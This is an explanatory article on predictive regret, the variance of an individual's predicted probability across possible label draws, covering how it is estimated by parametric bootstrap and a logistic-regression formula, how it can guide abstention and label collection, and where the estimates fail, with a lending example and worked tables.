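# Predictive regret as a trigger for abstention and data collection in high-stakes classification

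## What is predictive regret?

Predictive regret, or regret for short, measures how much one person's predicted probability depends on luck in the data behind the prediction. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) proposed it in *Observational Multiplicity* for models that estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a loan default or a heart attack. They suggested using it to decide when a model should withhold a prediction and which further outcomes are worth recording.

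A lender has records of past borrowers. Each record contains some features (income, existing debts, years in the job) and a training label, which is the recorded outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). A training procedure uses these records to produce a probabilistic classifier, a model that takes a new applicant's features and returns a probability, say a 20% chance of default. Clinics use similar models. Doctors in the United Kingdom use QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which helps them decide whether to prescribe statins. Most clinical models return a single number with no sign of how uncertain it is, a practice that *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) criticizes.

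The classifier has to predict a probability, which nobody can observe directly. If a borrower's true default risk is 20%, meaning that 20% of all people with the same recorded features default, the dataset still shows only a 1 (defaulted) or a 0 (repaid). Some borrowers who defaulted would have repaid with slightly better luck in the job market. A label draw is one complete set of outcomes for everyone in the training data. The lender has seen only one of the many label draws that could have happened to the same borrowers, and the same training procedure would have produced a somewhat different model from each of the others.

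### Two kinds of multiplicity

The existence of these alternative models is called observational multiplicity. It is easy to confuse with predictive multiplicity, an older idea in which the labels stay fixed and several models fit them about equally well but give different predictions for particular people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 cases, 25 at each corner of a square. The labels are positive on one diagonal and negative on the other, so a straight line can classify at most three corners correctly. Four different lines do so. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

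Something similar can happen with real data. In a dataset on reoffending from the news organisation ProPublica, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of people a different prediction from the best model's. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the near-equal models was used.

Predicted probabilities can conflict too. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five types of model on data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three of the models were equally good at ranking patients with a clot above patients without one, but they gave one patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold for classifying a patient as having a clot. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*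 (2022) lets the user set how large a difference counts as a conflict, since a 5% difference may matter in one application and only a 30% difference in another.

In observational multiplicity, the training procedure stays fixed and the labels vary. This multiplicity would remain even if the lender had settled every modelling choice and the procedure always returned one best model. A model trained on a different draw of the labels may well fit the actual labels worse than the lender's own model. It therefore need not belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models whose error on a given dataset is close to the best achievable. Using it would be just as justified, though, because it would have been the best model if the other labels had come up.

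### The definition

Definition 1 of George, Needell and Ustun turns this into a number for each person. Keep everybody's features as they are. Give each person j in the training data a new label, which is 1 with that person's true probability p\*ⱼ and 0 otherwise. Run the same training procedure on the new labels and note the probability p̂ᵢ that the refitted model predicts for person i. The regret of person i is the variance of that prediction over all possible label draws:

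regret(i) = Var(p̂ᵢ), where yⱼ ~ Bernoulli(p\*ⱼ) for every j and the features stay fixed.

Regret is a variance, so its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the prediction. A regret of 0.0004 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.02, which means the person's predicted risk would typically move by about two percentage points from one label draw to another. The definition uses true probabilities, which the lender does not have, so anyone using regret in practice must estimate it.

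### A worked example

Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two groups, and the model can learn nothing about one group from the other. Everyone in a group has the same features and so gets the same prediction, which is the share of that group's training members who defaulted. The true risk of default is 0.2 in both groups, but the training data includes 400 members of the large group and only 16 of the small one.

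A single label with probability p of being 1 has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The prediction is the average of n such labels. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the variance of that average is

regret = p(1 − p)/n.

| Group | Training members | True risk | Regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 2 percentage points |
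| Small | 16 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 percentage points |

These numbers affect applicants once the lender applies a rule to the prediction, such as refusing anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The small group's predicted risk exceeds 30% whenever five or more of its 16 training members default, which happens in about one label draw in five. The lender then refuses every applicant from the small group, although their true risk is 20%, the same as everyone else's. The large group's predicted risk would exceed 30% only if more than 120 members defaulted. That practically never happens, because the expected number is 80 and 120 is five standard deviations above it. The effect on decisions also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the small group's regret would still be 0.01, but it would change the decision in only about one label draw in 4,000.

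The assumption of independence can make the lender's prediction look more reliable than it is. If several members of the small group work at the same factory, its closure could push them into default together, and the prediction would vary more than the formula implies.

### What makes regret high

The formula shows two reasons regret can be high. The first is that p is close to one half. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25, so regret in a fixed group can never exceed 1/(4n). *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) also proves this bound. In a group of 16, the standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points when the true risk is 0.5, 10 points when it is 0.2 and 3.5 points when it is 0.02.

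The second is a scarcity of similar cases, which has a much larger effect in this example. The small group has a twenty-fifth as many members as the large group and therefore 25 times the regret. The standard deviation falls only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many people. Real models seldom treat groups in isolation. A logistic regression, for instance, learns about one applicant from others who are similar only in some respects. Similar cases are then scarce for applicants with unusual combinations of features. Riley and colleagues likewise note that risk estimates are less certain for patients with rare characteristics.

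*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a patient's predicted risk can change when a model is refitted to resampled data. Riley and colleagues fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to 40,830 patients, and the same kind of model to a random 500 of them. They then resampled each dataset many times and refitted the model. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2, the refitted models gave predictions between 0.15 and 0.25 with the full dataset, and between about 0 and 0.8 with 500 patients. The small-sample model scored slightly better on the usual summary measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.82 against 0.80), so anyone who checked only that measure would have missed the instability. These ranges don't estimate regret, because Riley and colleagues resampled whole patients, features and outcomes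 together, which includes a source of variation that regret leaves out.

The worked example also keeps its groups fixed, whereas many models use the labels to form the groups. A decision tree uses them to choose a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, then predicts the average outcome in each final group, or leaf. Cavus shows that p(1 − p)/n is the exact variance within a leaf if the questions stay the same, but new labels usually change them. On two credit datasets and one from bank marketing, Cavus put the variation from changes in the tree at between 7 and 15 times the variation within leaves. These ratios are rough, because the larger figure is the variance of predictions across retrained trees, which already includes some of the noise within leaves, but the simple formula can still be far too low for a tree.

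Regret does not measure whether a prediction is right. A model that returned 50% for every applicant, whatever the labels, would have zero regret and be useless. Cavus found a milder version of this problem when he forced trees to use larger leaves, which reduced the variation within leaves but made the predicted probabilities worse. Regret is also different from uncertainty about the outcome. The next borrower from the large group and the next from the small one are equally likely to default. More data can make the 20% estimate more precise, but it cannot settle in advance which borrowers will default.

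### Why "regret"?

The word "regret" comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make decisions one after another as data arrive, where it means the extra loss an algorithm suffers compared with the best fixed decision in hindsight. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Ustun co-wrote, had already applied the word to prediction. It draws a parallel between regret in online learning, which arises because nobody can foresee future randomness, and regret in learning from a fixed dataset, which arises because nobody can work out how randomness affected the data already collected. The lender is in the second situation, with outcomes already on file and no way to tell how much of the pattern in them was luck. The earlier paper uses the word for a different quantity, which concerns mistakes hidden by incorrect recorded labels,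 and other fields have their own meanings for it.

### Abstaining and collecting labels

George, Needell and Ustun's first use for regret is abstention. A model abstains when it withholds its prediction, usually so that a person or a further test can decide. The idea goes back at least to 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021). Coverage is the share of cases on which the model predicts, and selective error, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines formally, is its error rate on those cases. If a clinic's model sees 1,000 patients, abstains on 200 and errs on 40 of the remaining 800, its coverage is 80% and its selective error is 5%. A model can usually lower its selective error by predicting only in the easiest cases, but this reduces its coverage. Hendrickx and colleagues consider both extremes, high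 coverage with high error and low error with low coverage, inadequate for practical use.

A common rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) adopts, is to abstain when the probability of the more likely outcome falls below a threshold. That rule cannot separate the lender's two groups when the model predicts a 20% chance of default for both, because the probability of repayment is 80% in each. A rule that abstains when regret exceeds 0.001 would separate them, with the model predicting for the large group and passing applicants from the small group to a loan officer.

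The second use is active learning, which means choosing which unlabelled cases to have labelled instead of sampling them at random. In its most common form, the algorithm starts with a large pool of unlabelled cases whose features are known and can obtain the label of any of them. The hope, according to *Activized Learning* (2011), is to reach better accuracy with fewer labels. George, Needell and Ustun propose labelling the cases with the highest regret first.

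For the lender, this means collecting its next labels from the small group. Sixteen more outcomes there would cut regret from 0.01 to 0.005, and the standard deviation from 10 points to about 7. The same 16 outcomes in the large group would lower its regret only from 0.0004 to about 0.00038. But to get each outcome, the lender must make a loan and wait to see whether the borrower repays. Until it has enough outcomes, the small group's predictions remain as unsteady as before.

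## How can regret be estimated when each label was observed only once?

The direct way to measure regret would be to record a second outcome for everyone in the training data, retrain the model, and repeat until the spread of predictions became clear. A lender cannot do this because, as George and colleagues point out, nobody can go back and offer a new loan to someone who already appears in a loan-default dataset. Even a second loan to the same person would be a different case, since the borrower is older and the first loan is now part of their credit history. Lenders can usually get outcomes for new people, but these people have different features, so retraining on them mixes the effect of chance in the outcomes with the effect of who happened to apply.

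People with identical features would be a good substitute for repeated labels of the same person. If 16 borrowers match on every recorded feature, their outcomes are 16 draws from the same probability. Such matches are rare in detailed datasets, and without them a lender cannot tell from the data alone how random the outcomes were. For example, every applicant might have a 20% chance of default. Or a fifth of applicants might be certain to default and the rest certain to repay, depending on fine details of their features that follow no visible pattern. If no two applicants match, the lender's records look the same in both cases. But in the second case, drawing new labels would give the same labels again, so regret would be zero.

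Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a closely related result. Suppose no two people ever match on every feature, and a method's intervals must contain people's true probabilities 90% of the time, whatever the population looks like. If everyone's true risk is 20%, Barber's bound implies that the intervals must average at least 0.75 in length, however many borrowers the lender has on file. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that matches start to help, and intervals can shrink, once the number of possible feature combinations is well below the square of the number of records. For 10,000 records the square is 100 million, while ten features with ten equally common values each give 10 billion combinations.

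Any estimate of regret therefore needs an assumption about how risk varies from person to person. George and colleagues assume that the risks predicted by the lender's own model are roughly correct.

### Drawing new labels from the model

Their procedure, Algorithm 1, has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the actual labels.
2. Use it to predict a probability for every person in the training data.
3. Draw a new label for each person, which is 1 with the predicted probability and 0 otherwise. Leave the features alone.
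4. Refit the model to the new labels with the same training procedure, and note its new prediction for each person.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The variance of a person's predictions across the refitted models is their estimated regret.

This is a parametric bootstrap, a standard way of estimating variability by drawing new data from a fitted model. In the lender's small group of 16, suppose three members defaulted, so the model predicts a risk of 18.75%. One round of step 3 might produce five defaults and a new prediction of 31.25%, and the next round two defaults and a prediction of 12.5%. Over many rounds, the variance of the predictions approaches 0.1875 × 0.8125/16, or about 0.0095, which is close to the group's true regret of 0.01.

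George and colleagues used 300 rounds in their main experiments. If the refitted predictions are roughly normally distributed, the variance estimated from 300 rounds has a chance error of about 8%. More rounds would reduce this error, but not any error that comes from the fitted model. Cavus makes the same point about simulated labels in the leaves of a decision tree, where the simulation converges to the value implied by the leaf's observed default rate, which may differ from the true rate.

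### How the model's errors carry over

The procedure is circular. It needs the true probabilities, which are what the lender built the model to find, and it uses the model's predictions in their place. The estimate then depends on the same luck that it is supposed to measure. In the small group, where the true risk is 20% and the true regret is 0.01, the lender could get any of these results:

| Defaults among 16 | Share of label draws | Predicted risk | Estimated regret | Estimated standard deviation |
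|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% | 0 | 0 points |
| 1 | 11% | 6.25% | 0.0037 | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 25% | 18.75% | 0.0095 | 9.8 points |
| 6 | 6% | 37.5% | 0.0146 | 12.1 points |

The average estimate over all possible label draws is 0.0094, so the bias is small in this example. The top row is more worrying because it shows the case where nobody in the group defaults, which happens in about one label draw in 36. The model then predicts no risk, every simulated label is 0, and all the refitted models give the same prediction, so the lender gets an estimate of zero regret from 16 records.

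George and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in a footnote. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, the simulated labels never vary, and the estimated regret is zero for everyone. An extreme example is a model that memorises each training borrower's outcome and returns it as the prediction, so its predictions change whenever those labels do. For a borrower with a true risk of 20%, the true regret is 0.16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, but Algorithm 1 would estimate it as zero.

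Overfitting can also push the estimated variability up. In *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Zhao and Candès (2022) tested the same label-redrawing procedure on logistic regression with 4,000 simulated cases and 400 features. Across 10,000 repeated experiments, the estimates of one coefficient, whose true value was 4.78, had a standard deviation of 1.34. The bootstrap, applied to a single dataset, estimated that standard deviation as 1.55, and its refitted values of the coefficient averaged 8.68.

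This happens because logistic regression with this many features tends to exaggerate how strongly they predict the outcome. Labels drawn from the fitted model contain the exaggeration, and refitting adds to it. In some draws the features may separate the 1s from the 0s perfectly, in which case no finite coefficients fit best. It isn't clear which way this would bias regret, because larger coefficients also push predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, where they vary less. To correct for the exaggeration, Zhao and Candès shrink the coefficients before drawing the labels, which brought the estimated standard deviation to 1.39.

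Linear models can err in the other direction. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) examines a similar bootstrap that keeps the features fixed and redraws only the noise. It finds that when there are many features, the confidence intervals miss the true coefficients far more often than they should. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, studied several resampling methods and found them reliable only when rows far outnumber features. With more features than rows, the estimates were inconsistent even with the best choice of regularization, a penalty that keeps coefficients small. This is a concern for a hospital with 500 patients and 200 measurements for each, but much less so for a lender with 100,000 borrowers and a dozen features.

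*Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) perturbs the observed outcomes instead of simulating labels from predicted probabilities. It randomly changes the signs of the gaps between outcomes and predictions, then refits the model. This version assumes symmetric noise, which yes-or-no outcomes have only when the risk is exactly 50%. *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025) extends the method to asymmetric noise but requires a second refit. Both methods bound the model's average excess error across everyone, so a lender could not use them to identify which applicants have unstable predictions.

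### Is the model's own confidence enough?

George and colleagues defend their estimate even when the model is wrong. They argue that a lender who uses a model shows some confidence in it. The simulated labels are plausible under that model, so the variation they cause follows from what the lender has already accepted.

This defence works better for high estimates than for low ones. If an applicant's estimated regret is high, a lender who trusts the model has to accept that outcomes that are plausible under the model would have led to a different prediction, and a lender who doesn't trust it shouldn't rely on the prediction anyway. A low estimate is reassuring only if the lender already has good reason to trust the model, as the memorising model shows.

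Checking the model's calibration on new cases gives some of that reason. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk go on to default. The memorising model would fail this check on new borrowers. But an overall check can miss errors in small groups. If the model predicted a 5% risk for the lender's small group, where the true risk is 20%, the average prediction over all 416 borrowers would be off by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. The lender would have to check the small group separately, and would have few outcomes to compare with the predictions.

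The lender could also use two models, taking the probabilities in step 2 from a well-calibrated model and refitting the model in use in step 4. For the memorising model, this would give roughly the right regret of 0.16. The algorithm allows this because it needs only some approximation to the true probabilities. But the lender could no longer argue that the estimate follows from the model in use, and would have to justify the well-calibrated model separately.

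### A formula for logistic regression

For logistic regression, a short calculation can replace the refitting. The model multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, x′θ, where x is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. The predicted probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x′θ)).

Training picks the weights that minimize the model's loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the labels. Let θ\* be the weights fitted to the actual labels, and pⱼ the resulting prediction for person j. Now draw new labels ỹⱼ from these predictions. At θ\*, the slope of the loss on the new labels is

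g = Σⱼ (pⱼ − ỹⱼ)xⱼ.

Each new label equals pⱼ on average, so g is zero on average. Each label has variance pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so the covariance matrix of g, which describes how its entries vary together, is

H = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)xⱼxⱼ′.

The same matrix H also gives the curvature of the loss at θ\*. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature to estimate where the minimum is. One Newton step from θ\* puts the refitted weights at about θ\* − H⁻¹g. Their covariance matrix is then H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹, so the variance of person i's score is xᵢ′H⁻¹xᵢ. This variance, called the person's leverage, is large when the training data contain little information about people with that combination of features.

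The last step turns variation in the score into variation in the probability. A small change in the score changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance has to be multiplied by the square of that factor. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. It gives

Qᵢ = pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)² xᵢ′H⁻¹xᵢ.

The lender's two groups can be encoded with one feature each, so that x is (1, 0) for the large group and (0, 1) for the small one. H then has n × p(1 − p) for each group on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Leverage is 1/(np(1 − p)), so Q is p²(1 − p)²/(np(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)/n, the same formula as in the original example. With a risk of 0.2, leverage is 1/64 in the large group and 1/2.56 in the small one. Multiplying each by 0.16² gives the same regrets as before.

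The calculation also shows how much each label contributes. Person i's prediction changes by about pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ′H⁻¹xⱼ when person j's label changes from 0 to 1. Q is the sum of the squares of these changes, each multiplied by its label's variance. In the small group, each label moves the prediction by 1/16, so Q is 16 × 0.16 × (1/16)² = 0.01. A lender could use this breakdown to see which past outcomes an applicant's prediction depends on most.

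Q avoids refitting, but it is circular in the same way as Algorithm 1, because in practice the lender must take p and H from the fitted model.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The Newton step and the delta method are both approximations. Theorem 4 of George and colleagues limits the error they cause. If labels come from a logistic model, then the variance of the refitted prediction differs from Qᵢ by at most εQᵢ, where

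ε = 104 × d × Xmax × [log(n × Xmax/Xmin) + Xmax‖θ\*‖] / √λmin.

The theorem applies only if n is at least 4, H can be inverted and ε is below 1. Here n is the number of rows, d is the number of features, and log is the natural logarithm. Xmax and Xmin are the lengths of the longest and shortest feature vectors, and ‖θ\*‖ is the length of the weight vector. The smallest eigenvalue of H, λmin, measures how much information the data contain about the combination of features they cover worst.

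With 10 features, and with every feature vector and the weight vector of length 1, the error term ε is 1,040 × (log n + 1)/√λmin. The ten eigenvalues of H add up to at most n/4, so the smallest, λmin, is at most n/40. Even if λmin reaches that limit, ε falls below 1 only at about 27 billion rows. An ε just under 1 still allows the variance to be anywhere from almost zero to almost twice Q. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the lender would need about 3.9 trillion rows.

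The formula can work well with far less data than the theorem requires. In the two-group example, ε is about 1,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Yet Q exactly equals the true regret when it is calculated with the true risk, as long as a group without defaults gets a prediction of zero. George and colleagues say that their constant of 104 is larger than necessary because several steps of the proof use loose bounds. But even if the constant were 1, the same 10-feature example would need about 860,000 rows.

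Their simulations, in which they knew the true probabilities, are better evidence for ordinary datasets. Q was close to the actual regret for most people, including in a bank-marketing dataset of about 41,000 rows that did not meet the theorem's condition. The theory does show that the approximation improves with more data, since ε shrinks at least as fast as log n/√n when rows are drawn from a suitable fixed population.

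The theorem also does not resolve the circularity, because it compares the variance of the refitted predictions with Q calculated from the same probabilities that generated the labels. If one member of the small group has defaulted, the lender will calculate a Q of 0.0037, and the theorem does not limit how far this can be from the true regret of 0.01.

### Cheaper alternatives to refitting

Other models have no simple formula like Q, so the lender has to refit them or find another approximation. Refitting is often feasible. George and colleagues estimated regret for a model made of many decision trees trained on nearly 10 million mortgages. But if a model takes eight hours to train, 300 refits take 100 days on one machine.

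Refitting the model fewer times saves time. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) shows that even one refit can give a confidence interval that is valid for large samples, though using so few refits makes the interval wider. This is less useful for comparing people by regret, because a variance estimated from five refits has a random error of about 70%.

A linear approximation can also replace refitting, as in the derivation of Q. The infinitesimal jackknife estimates how a fitted model would change in response to small changes in the weight of each training case. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, 2018) reports that this method can be ten times faster than refitting and gives bounds on its error. Influence functions use the same calculation to trace a prediction back to individual training examples.

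*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) gives a general formula for estimating the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. The formula combines the prediction's sensitivity to each of the model's parameters with a matrix describing how uncertain those parameters are. For logistic regression, one version of it reduces to Q. The method requires no retraining and about one extra gradient calculation per prediction. In tests on a weather-forecasting system, it performed about as well as an ensemble, a set of separately trained models, with less computation.

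The formula also works for quantities calculated from a prediction. In an example from Schmitt and colleagues, a model predicts one-year survival, and a clinic raises that prediction to the tenth power to get ten-year survival. If the one-year prediction is 98% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, ten-year survival is about 82% with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. So a one-year prediction that looks stable can still vary too much to support a decision based on ten-year survival.

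Another version of the formula is meant for models whose assumptions are wrong. In logistic regression, it replaces the assumed label variance p(1 − p) with the squared gap between each observed label and its prediction, so the estimate depends less on the noise the model assumes. But these gaps include the model's errors as well as random variation in the labels, so the estimate will tend to be too high where the model is badly wrong. If a model memorises its labels, the gaps and the estimate are both zero.

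The main obstacle for neural networks is the size of the matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Schmitt and colleagues suggest simplified versions, such as keeping only the diagonal. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) instead approximates the matrix from its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, replace the trained network with a linear approximation and create an ensemble from that, often with a fraction of the computation that competing methods need.

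It is less clear that these methods predict the effect of retraining, which is what regret measures. The derivation of Q assumes that the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss usually has many. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to language models, therefore treats its scores as estimates of how the trained model responds when a sentence is given more weight, not as direct predictions of retraining without that sentence. Influence functions may also work poorly when training stopped before the model had settled, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). An alternative called unrolled differentiation follows a training example's effect through every step of training, so it doesn't need the model to have settled.

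Neural networks trained on identical labels can also differ, because training usually starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the dataset. Anyone estimating regret by refitting a network would have to separate this variation from the variation caused by the labels. They could retrain several times on each set of simulated labels, measure how much the predictions vary when the labels stay the same, and subtract that from the total, but this multiplies an already large number of refits.

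A quick way to estimate regret for a neural network is to refit only its last layer, but this could make predictions look far more stable than they are. In a yes-or-no classifier, the last layer is often a logistic regression on features calculated by the earlier layers, so the formula for Q applies directly if those layers stay fixed. But the earlier layers also learned from the observed labels, and a different draw of labels would have changed them too. Refitting only the last layer leaves out this variation, much as a fixed tree leaves out changes in its questions. There seems to be no published test of this method as an estimate of regret.

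The same is true of regret in large or fine-tuned models more generally. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) makes influence functions practical for large language models, but uses them to trace outputs to training data. The closest work is probably *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024), which studies language models fine-tuned on tabular data like the lender's. It treats repeated fine-tuning as impractical, so it estimates a prediction's stability from a single model by sampling points around the person's position in the model's internal representation. This score correlates with how much separately fine-tuned models disagree. However, those models are not fine-tuned on redrawn labels, so the score measures predictive multiplicity and may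 not rank applicants in the same order as regret.

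## How accurate are the estimates?

A lender cannot calculate true regret from its own records, so testing the estimates requires simulated outcomes. A researcher can set each person's true risk, generate labels from it, calculate the true regret, and compare the estimate with it.

George and colleagues ran this kind of test on three datasets: measurements used to diagnose breast cancer, a bank's telemarketing records, and data on patients examined for sleep apnea. They kept the real features and replaced the labels. To get realistic risks, they fitted a regularized logistic regression to the original labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew many sets of labels from these probabilities and refitted the model to each set, which gave them every person's true regret.

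They then acted as if they had only one set of labels and estimated regret with Algorithm 1, using 300 redraws. They repeated this for 100 different starting sets of labels, all drawn from the same true probabilities, so each person had one true regret and 100 estimates of it. This required 30,000 refits for each dataset and type of model.

### Logistic regression and random forests

The formula Q came close to the true regret in the logistic regression tests. The only notable exceptions were some groups in the bank data and one apnea patient. This supports the approximations behind Q, but it doesn't show how well a lender can estimate regret from one set of labels.

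The results for Algorithm 1 are less reassuring. With logistic regression, the 100 estimates for a typical person centred on the true regret but varied a lot, especially in the breast cancer data. George and colleagues also tested random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. The random forest estimates for each person varied less but often centred on the wrong value. With both types of model, people with higher true regret still tended to get higher estimates. George and colleagues present these comparisons as scatter plots and give no summary figure for the size of the errors.

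The test was easier for logistic regression than real data would be. The true risks came from a logistic model with the same features, so the fitted model had the right form. The random forest did not have this advantage, so its results are a better guide to what happens when a model only approximates the true risks.

Part of the forests' error may come from how they predict on their own training data. A standard bootstrap resample includes any given borrower about 63% of the time. If the trees are fully grown, every tree trained on a borrower who defaulted will predict a default for that borrower. The forest's predicted risk is then at least about 63%, even if the true risk was 20%. Algorithm 1 would draw new labels from these distorted probabilities. A lender could avoid this by drawing each borrower's labels from the predictions of only the trees not trained on that borrower. George and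 colleagues did not test this remedy.

### Why a good median is not enough

In the plots, a dot marks the median of each person's 100 estimates. A lender can't see that median because it has only one set of labels. It gets one estimate per person, which could be any of the 100. George and colleagues also note that estimates that are good on average would not be enough.

Extra redraws don't solve the problem, because most of the spread comes from the starting labels. Averaging the estimates for similar people doesn't help much either, because those estimates all come from the same labels. If the labels make one person's regret look too low, they probably do the same for the others.

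When a lender looks for the applicants with the highest estimated regret, some will also be at the top of the list because their estimates happen to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured it in a simpler setting. They simulated noisy scores for many candidates, picked the highest scorer, and calculated a standard 90% confidence interval for that candidate's true value. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets when the candidates did not really differ, and in 89% when one candidate was clearly better than the rest. By the same logic, a list of high-regret applicants is most trustworthy when a few applicants have far higher regret than everyone else.

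### The outliers in the bank data

The largest errors for logistic regression were in the bank data. A group of people there had much higher true regret than everyone else, and Algorithm 1 usually underestimated it. Its estimates for these people also varied widely from one set of labels to another.

George and colleagues traced the unusual results to three rare categories. All the features in this dataset, such as type of job, are categorical, and the model has a separate weight for each category. The three rare categories had 14, 16 and 80 people, out of 41,188.

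More data about other people does little to improve the estimates for these people. When an unregularized logistic regression has a separate weight for a category, fitting makes the average prediction in that category equal to the share of its members with a positive outcome. The average prediction for the category of 14 therefore depends on only 14 labels.

A simplified example shows why the estimates for such a category are usually too low. Suppose all 14 people are alike, and each has a 10% chance of accepting the bank's offer. Their true regret is 0.1 × 0.9/14, or about 0.0064, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The estimate depends on how many of them accepted:

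- In 23% of label draws nobody accepted, and the estimate is zero.
- In 36% of draws one person accepted, and the estimate is 0.0047.
- In the remaining 41% at least two accepted, and the estimate is usually 0.0087 or more.

The average estimate is 7% too low, but the median estimate is 0.0047, about a quarter below the true value. If the bank flagged everyone whose estimated regret was above 0.005, it would miss this whole category in 59% of label draws.

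These three categories contain only 110 people, or 0.3% of the dataset, so they would barely affect the average error over everybody. But a measure of regret is supposed to find people like them.

Rare categories also explain why Theorem 4 gives no guarantee for this dataset. A category of 14 people limits λmin, the information about the worst-covered combination of features, to 14/4, or 3.5. With 41,188 rows, the error term ε is then at least 590 times the number of features, but the guarantee requires ε to be below 1. Adding millions of rows would not help unless some of the new people belonged to the rare category.

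For some people in the bank data, Q was far too high instead. George and colleagues link this to the rare categories too, but do not work out the cause. One possible reason is that Q treats the prediction as a straight-line function of the labels, whereas a real probability levels off near 0 or 1.

The bank could merge a rare category with a similar one, or use regularization to shrink the category's weight towards zero. Either would make the predictions more stable, but the bank would be assuming that people in the rare category resemble other customers. If it has no reason to assume this, it would be safer to treat regret in the category as unknown, whatever the estimate.

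### Leaf regret and structural regret

For decision trees, Cavus splits regret into two parts. Leaf regret is the variance within a fixed leaf, p(1 − p)/n. Structural regret is meant to capture variation from changes in the tree.

Cavus tested this split on datasets about credit card customers in Taiwan, home-equity loans and bank marketing. As in the tests by George and colleagues, a logistic regression supplied the true probabilities. Cavus drew 200 sets of labels from it for each dataset and grew a tree on each set. The sum of leaf regret and structural regret matched the simulated variance of the predictions almost perfectly.

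The table gives the average size of each part. The last column is a correction, explained further on.

| Dataset | Leaf regret | Structural regret | Reported ratio | Ratio without double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

These are ratios of variances, so the gap is smaller in percentage points. For the Taiwanese customers, leaf regret corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point and structural regret to about 3.8 points. For home-equity loans the figures are 3.9 and 10.3 points.

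### Does the split add up?

The law of total variance gives a way to check the split. If S stands for the structure of the tree, meaning its questions and the leaves they create, then the variance of a prediction is

Var(p̂) = E[Var(p̂ | S)] + Var(E[p̂ | S]).

The term E[Var(p̂ | S)] is the noise within a fixed structure, averaged over structures, which leaf regret is supposed to measure. The term Var(E[p̂ | S]) measures how much the average prediction changes from one structure to another.

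Cavus defines structural regret differently, as the variance of the tree's actual prediction across retrained trees. As printed, this definition already includes all of Var(p̂), so adding leaf regret to it counts the leaf noise twice.

Suppose new labels are equally likely to produce either of two trees. One puts an applicant in a leaf with an average prediction of 15%, and the other in a leaf with an average of 25%. In both, the noise within the leaf has a variance of 0.0004. Switching between the trees moves the prediction 5 percentage points either side of 20%, which adds a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.0029. Cavus's definition of structural regret already gives 0.0029, so adding leaf regret would raise the sum to 0.0033, which is too high.

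If the reported figures follow the printed definition, subtracting leaf regret from structural regret corrects them. This lowers each ratio by one, as the last column of the table shows. Changes in the tree would still account for most of the variation.

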